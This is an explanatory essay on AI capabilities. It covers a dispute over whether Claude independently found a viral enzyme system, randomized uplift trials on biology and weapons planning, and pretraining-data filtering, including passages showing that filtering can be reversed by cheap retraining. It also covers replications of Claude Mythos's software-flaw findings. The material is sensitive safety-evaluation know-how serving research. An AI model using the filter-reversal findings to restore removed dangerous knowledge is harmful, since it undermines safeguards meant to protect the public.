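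Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and said he could not show that it had. He said information about his research might have reached the model through training, or people at Anthropic might have contributed more prior knowledge and direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. He told CNN that he found the second explanation more plausible.

The Insider reports that Anthropic said it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. But Anthropic's training summary for Claude Opus 5 lists data from users who allow its use, so to answer fully, Anthropic would have to say whether Mythos 5 was trained on such data and whether the settings on Mestre's account allowed it.

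### What the evidence suggests about ART

The technical report contains some evidence that Claude found the array by reading the DNA. The instructions did not mention repeats, and the session transcripts show the agent reading the sequence before it described the pattern. Yoon and colleagues trace the behaviour to signals inside Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA. When Anthropic gave the sequence directly to its most capable models, they detected the array in at least 90% of attempts. A model that can do this does not need a dissertation describing the array to find it.

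Anthropic also ran the whole search ten more times. The agents found the same group of enzymes nearly every time, but they never loaded the neighbouring DNA, so they missed the array in all ten runs. If each run had a 26% chance of finding it, ten misses would happen only about 5% of the time, so the true chance was probably below 26%. This makes the original success look rather lucky. The ten misses also count somewhat against a leak through training, because a model that had learned about repeats beside these enzymes should have been more likely to look there. This evidence is not conclusive, since models often fail to recall facts they have stored.

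All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which wants to show that Claude can make discoveries. It also covers how the agent saw the repeats in more detail than why the agents were looking near these enzymes. Their instructions were to use unknown partner genes next to the enzyme as a clue, which directed them to roughly the right place. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, and that the lead author used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared the Nobel Prize for CRISPR. That fits Mestre's second explanation. But the direction need not have come from his drafts, because biologists had already published examples of reverse transcriptases that work with a partner protein and RNA encoded beside them.

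Mestre also says his group found the RNA molecules in the same 2022 experimental data that Anthropic says Claude located for itself. SMARTmania describes earlier published measurements of a virus that infects staphylococci, in which these RNAs made up as much as 8% of all the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. Anyone who looked could find a signal that strong. If few such datasets exist, two groups studying these enzymes would probably use the same one. The DNA and the measurements were already public, so ART may be another case of undiscovered public knowledge, which Mestre's group discovered first and did not publish.

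Independent discoveries in the same area are common. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a Stanford team had separately described a system similar to, but distinct from, the enzyme system a Claude model spotted, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

The dispute appears unresolved. Anthropic posted a preprint on October 11. Five days later, Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) noted that outsiders could not compare the two bodies of work because Mestre's was still unpublished. Publishing his drafts, with dates, could establish that he was first, but it would not show whether Claude had learned from them.

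Anthropic could do more to settle that by letting an independent auditor search Mythos 5's training data for distinctive sentences from the drafts. It could also ask the model about these enzymes without giving it the DNA or access to the internet. If Mythos 5 then described the repeats, it must have learned about them in training, probably from private text, since no publication is known to describe them. Meanwhile, Mestre is ending the projects he worked on with Claude, and Finkelstein expects many scientists to hesitate to give unpublished results to such tools.

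### Why a match with private work proves little

It is tempting to reason that Claude had access to the Copenhagen drafts, that its finding matches them, and that it must therefore have used them. How far a match should change anyone's mind depends on how likely it would have been without a leak:

odds of a leak after the match = odds before × (chance of a match with a leak / chance of a match without one)

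The following numbers are invented. Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 20 that Mestre's work reached the model. With a leak, the chance of a match like this is 90%. Without one, it is still 30%, because both groups studied the same enzymes with the same data. The match raises the odds to 3 to 20, a probability of 13%.

Suppose Anthropic's report had also repeated an arbitrary slip from the drafts, such as a mislabelled virus. If the chance of that were 30% with a leak and 0.1% without one, the same starting odds would rise to 15 to 1, or a 94% probability of a leak. None of the reports on the dispute mentions such a slip. A correct scientific finding is weak evidence of copying because others can make the same finding independently. A private fact that nobody could derive, such as the price in an unpublished contract, would be much stronger evidence.

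A single announcement can also combine results with different origins. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that bacteria and viruses can make vaults, hollow barrel-shaped particles that biologists discovered in rat cells in 1986 and whose function is still unknown. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) says researchers used Claude to search a database of 15 billion proteins for relatives of the main vault protein. They found some in 29 large groups of bacteria, in four groups of archaea (another type of single-celled organism) and in viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers then put candidate genes into *E. coli*. Fifteen yielded protein that could be purified, and seven of those proteins assembled into vault-like particles. One particle from a virus had 96 copies of the protein, compared with 78 in a human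 vault.

Edward Marcotte, a biochemist at the University of Texas, was not surprised by the database search, because earlier studies had already pointed to such proteins in bacteria and their viruses. He saw the experimental proof that the particles form as the real advance. Claude could have drawn the search findings from published papers and databases, but the count of 96 was not in them, and the researchers had to measure it. Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and had joined the project as an adviser a month earlier, found it hard to say how much of the credit belonged to Claude and how much to Anthropic's money.

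## Whether a model gives people more than public sources do

People who ask a model for help usually care whether the answer gets them further than a search engine would, not whether it is new to science. People often argue that a model adds no risk on dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, because everything it can tell a user is already online.

### The argument that everything is already online

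The strongest version of the argument has two parts. First, models learn many of their facts from public text, so a malicious person could find the same facts without a model. Second, a lack of facts rarely stops such a person, because making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. Restricting a model would then be a heavy burden on honest users and hardly hinder anyone dangerous.

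Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this line of thought into a method for judging how much risk open-weight models add. An analyst first names the threat and who would carry it out, then establishes how much of the risk exists without the models and what defences people already have. Next, the analyst looks for evidence that the models add to the risk, asks how easily people could defend against any added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They noted that open models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but that the internet already offered it, and that two early studies had found no significant advantage over internet access.

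The same method can also show that a model adds a lot. Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers in early 2024 already had good tools. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People could already make such images with photo-editing software, but AI image generators made it much easier for non-experts.

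Similarly, the main reply to the argument is that something can be possible with public tools and still be out of reach for most people. Even without unpublished information, a model can pick out the relevant passage from thousands of pages, explain it at the reader's level, find the mistake in a failed attempt, and increasingly do the work itself. Measuring how much this helps requires an experiment.

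The answer also depends on what one compares the model with. A new open-weight model may add almost nothing to the ones people can already download, but many such releases can add up. If each of ten releases raised the chance of completing a task by 5% relative to the one before, no single release would look important, but together they would raise it by 63%.

### How researchers measure uplift

An uplift trial works much like a drug trial. Researchers recruit people with similar backgrounds and assign them at random to two groups, because people who choose to use models may already be more capable than those who don't. One group usually has the internet alone, and the other has a model as well. Everyone attempts the same task, and ideally the graders don't know who had the model. A simple measure is the risk ratio,

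success rate with the model / success rate with the internet alone,

which is 1 if the model makes no difference and 2 if it doubles the chance of success. The researchers also have to keep the internet group away from AI, including the summaries that search engines now put above their results.

Early trials were small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes RAND's 2024 study, in which 15 teams planned a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. The viability of their plans did not differ significantly (p = 0.64), meaning that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. The study used models from summer 2023, and with 15 teams it could have detected only a very large effect, so it is poor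 evidence about models three years newer.

### A trial in a real laboratory

The largest trial of hands-on work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the trial used a harmless virus. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Staff taught everyone laboratory safety and the basics of using a model, but did not explain how to do the tasks.

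Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which was the trial's main measure. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% range from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

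The other results suggest a modest benefit. People with models did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. An analysis added after the trial combined all the tasks and estimated a 1.4-fold rise in success on a typical one, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers also tracked 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the people with models reached the step.

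Experts and skilled forecasters had expected a much bigger effect, with success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 had already beaten 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But experts write such questions, using the right technical terms. A novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells and equipment.

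Many people took the result as evidence that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, acquired only through practice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that bad advice also contributed. They studied the notebooks and chat transcripts of the participants with models for one task, which required choosing the right pieces of DNA from a list and then joining them. The original analysis had counted 56 people as requesting the right pieces, but many of them had also requested wrong ones, and only 29 used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on step may have been 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

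The 41% may be too favourable, since people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. But choosing the pieces requires only a computer, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. This step is also a good example of help that goes beyond repeating public text, because participants had to work out the answer from their particular list. A search engine could at best have taught them the method.

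A repeat of the trial with current models could therefore find more uplift. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that models' recent gains on biology tests were concentrated in the difficult tasks that researchers think matter most for real risks. But the trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which someone working alone would also have to do.

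### Tasks that need only a computer

Models help novices much more when the whole task is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of hard biology questions, with up to 13 hours for the longest. With models, they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). A critical commentary, *Novice Uplift?*, puts accuracy at 5% without models and 17% with them, so people with models still got most answers wrong. Those rounded figures give a ratio of only 3.4, probably because the published ratio includes a statistical adjustment.

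Experts had tried four of the eight sets without AI, and novices with models beat them on three of those. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may explain some of the difference. For one set, the researchers gave the novices the published paper behind the problem. They think this probably reduced the measured benefit, because a model can also help with finding the right paper.

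Models working alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices did not know how to get the best answers out of them. A trial like this measures people's skill with models as well as the models' ability, so it can understate what someone would gain by leaving the whole task to the model.

These trials also recruited people with little training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

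### Expert answers that add little

Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, tested how much an unreleased model helped people plan attacks. They recruited 527 people, most with a little relevant education, and gave them fictional scenarios involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group planned with the model from the start, another had only internet search, and a third planned without the model and then used it to revise their plans. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones the model had influenced. Amazon counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans.

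| Type of weapon | Share of model's instructions rated expert-level | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The chemical result fits the "already online" argument. The model often gave expert-level instructions, yet the plans people made with it were not much better than those made with a search engine. But the same model, tested in the same way, added a lot for radiological weapons and little for the other types, so neither side of the debate can generalise from one type of weapon.

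Amazon then changed the model's training and its content filter, and reports that the new version no longer crossed the thresholds. Amazon was testing its own model against thresholds it had helped to set. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts had to estimate which ones would work.

Developers have to decide on safeguards before such evidence is conclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because, according to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain or make such weapons. Zhang and colleagues add that Anthropic's own trials had shown notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Opus 4 was also among the models in the laboratory trial that began the next month and found no significant benefit. The two results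 are compatible, because being unable to rule out a risk is a much weaker claim than having measured uplift, and the laboratory trial could not rule out a large effect either.

### What happens when developers remove the text

Uplift trials measure how much more people can do with a model than without it, but they can't show where the model's ability came from. Researchers can test that by training a new model on the same data with some of the text removed.

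O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each, using the same design and number of tokens. For some of the models, they first removed documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main collection, including many harmless ones.

The researchers then tested the models on questions about subjects close to biological weapons. On the original multiple-choice test, always picking the longest of the four options scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities, such as general knowledge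 and common-sense reasoning.

The models differed mainly in their training documents, so this is causal evidence that the knowledge came from the removed documents. It also shows that a model of this size could not work out the missing facts from the remaining text.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found the same pattern with medicine, which they used as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They removed individual medical words and passages from the training data. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, scored near chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. It predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the compute. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to cutting compute about 30-fold.

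The effect of filtering grew with model size, so larger models did not make up for the missing text by reasoning. Frontier models might, since those that settled famous mathematical conjectures in 2026 can derive far more than a model with 1.8 billion weights. Filtering also has limits at any model size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that it seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

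The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still answer the biology questions when the researchers put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt. They lacked the facts but had learned from other documents how to read and use a technical text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the model might add little, since someone who can find the right text could simply read it. This is true for a trained biologist, but a novice may need the model to explain the text.

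Anyone who has the missing data can also restore the knowledge by training the model on it. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that work with protein sequences instead of words. This made the larger models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but further training on the removed sequences restored the lost performance. The computing for this further training cost at most about $80, even for the largest model, which has 3 billion weights.

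The *Deep Ignorance* models resisted such retraining for up to 10,000 steps, far longer than models with safeguards added after pretraining. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filtering in these models would also cost less than $100 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues expect good text to be harder to get than the computing, since the text collection and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to produce. Filtering is therefore a weak barrier to someone with technical skill and the right documents, but a stronger one to a novice, who could otherwise just ask the model for the answers.

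### Whether public models reproduced Claude Mythos's findings

In computer security, people have mostly compared one model with another. As Fort recounts in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, including a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. Anthropic first gave the model only to selected companies and open-source developers so they could secure important systems before similar models became widely available. Several security specialists replied that public models could already find the same flaws.

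Fort's company, AISLE, sells a system for finding such flaws. It gave eight small or cheap models pieces of code containing flaws that Anthropic had publicised, with some explanation of the surrounding program. All eight found a serious flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, including a model that uses only 3.6 billion weights per token and costs $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One model recovered the full explanation, while another classified the code as secure. None of the models AISLE asked found the method Mythos used to get around a practical obstacle to exploiting the FreeBSD flaw. Some suggested other methods, which AISLE did not test.

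Fort acknowledges that this did not test whether the models could search a whole program. At a reader's suggestion, AISLE also gave six of the models the corrected FreeBSD code to see whether they would recognise that it was safe.

| Model | Found the flaw (of 3 runs) | Recognised the corrected code as safe (of 3 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 | 2 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 | 1 |
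| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 | 0 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 | 0 |

Three of the six models reported a flaw every time, whether or not there was one. False alarms do little harm when someone has already picked out the faulty code, but they can make a search useless. If a program has 100,000 functions, 10 of them faulty, and a model flags all 10 along with 10% of the sound ones, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms, and only about one report in a thousand will be right.

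Other testers gave the models more code to search. In Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks*, five models each searched the whole file containing the OpenBSD flaw eight times, and none produced a completely correct finding. Qwen 3.6-plus came closest, naming the right function in all eight runs but only once as its main finding. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with a procedure that split the code into chunks. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three of Vidoc's attempts and GPT-5.4 in none. APNIC Blog's *Finding zero days with any model* (August 2026) also reports replicating the findings with commercial models, and credits the software that directs the models' work.

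The models in these tests had an easier starting point than Mythos. The testers already knew that the flaws existed and where they were, and even directing a model to a single file is a large hint when a big program can have hundreds of thousands of files. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* makes a similar objection to AISLE's tests, in which the models were told which code to examine and given hints about it. But Mythos also had help, because Anthropic's software ranked the files by how exposed they were to attack and checked the results.

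The replications are good evidence that public models could analyse some of these flaws once someone had narrowed the search, but much weaker evidence that the same models would have found the flaws themselves. A fair comparison would give Mythos Preview and a public model the same complete programs, supporting software and budget, and count confirmed flaws and false alarms. Any lead Mythos Preview had in April may also have been short-lived, since the best open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by about four to seven months in computer security.
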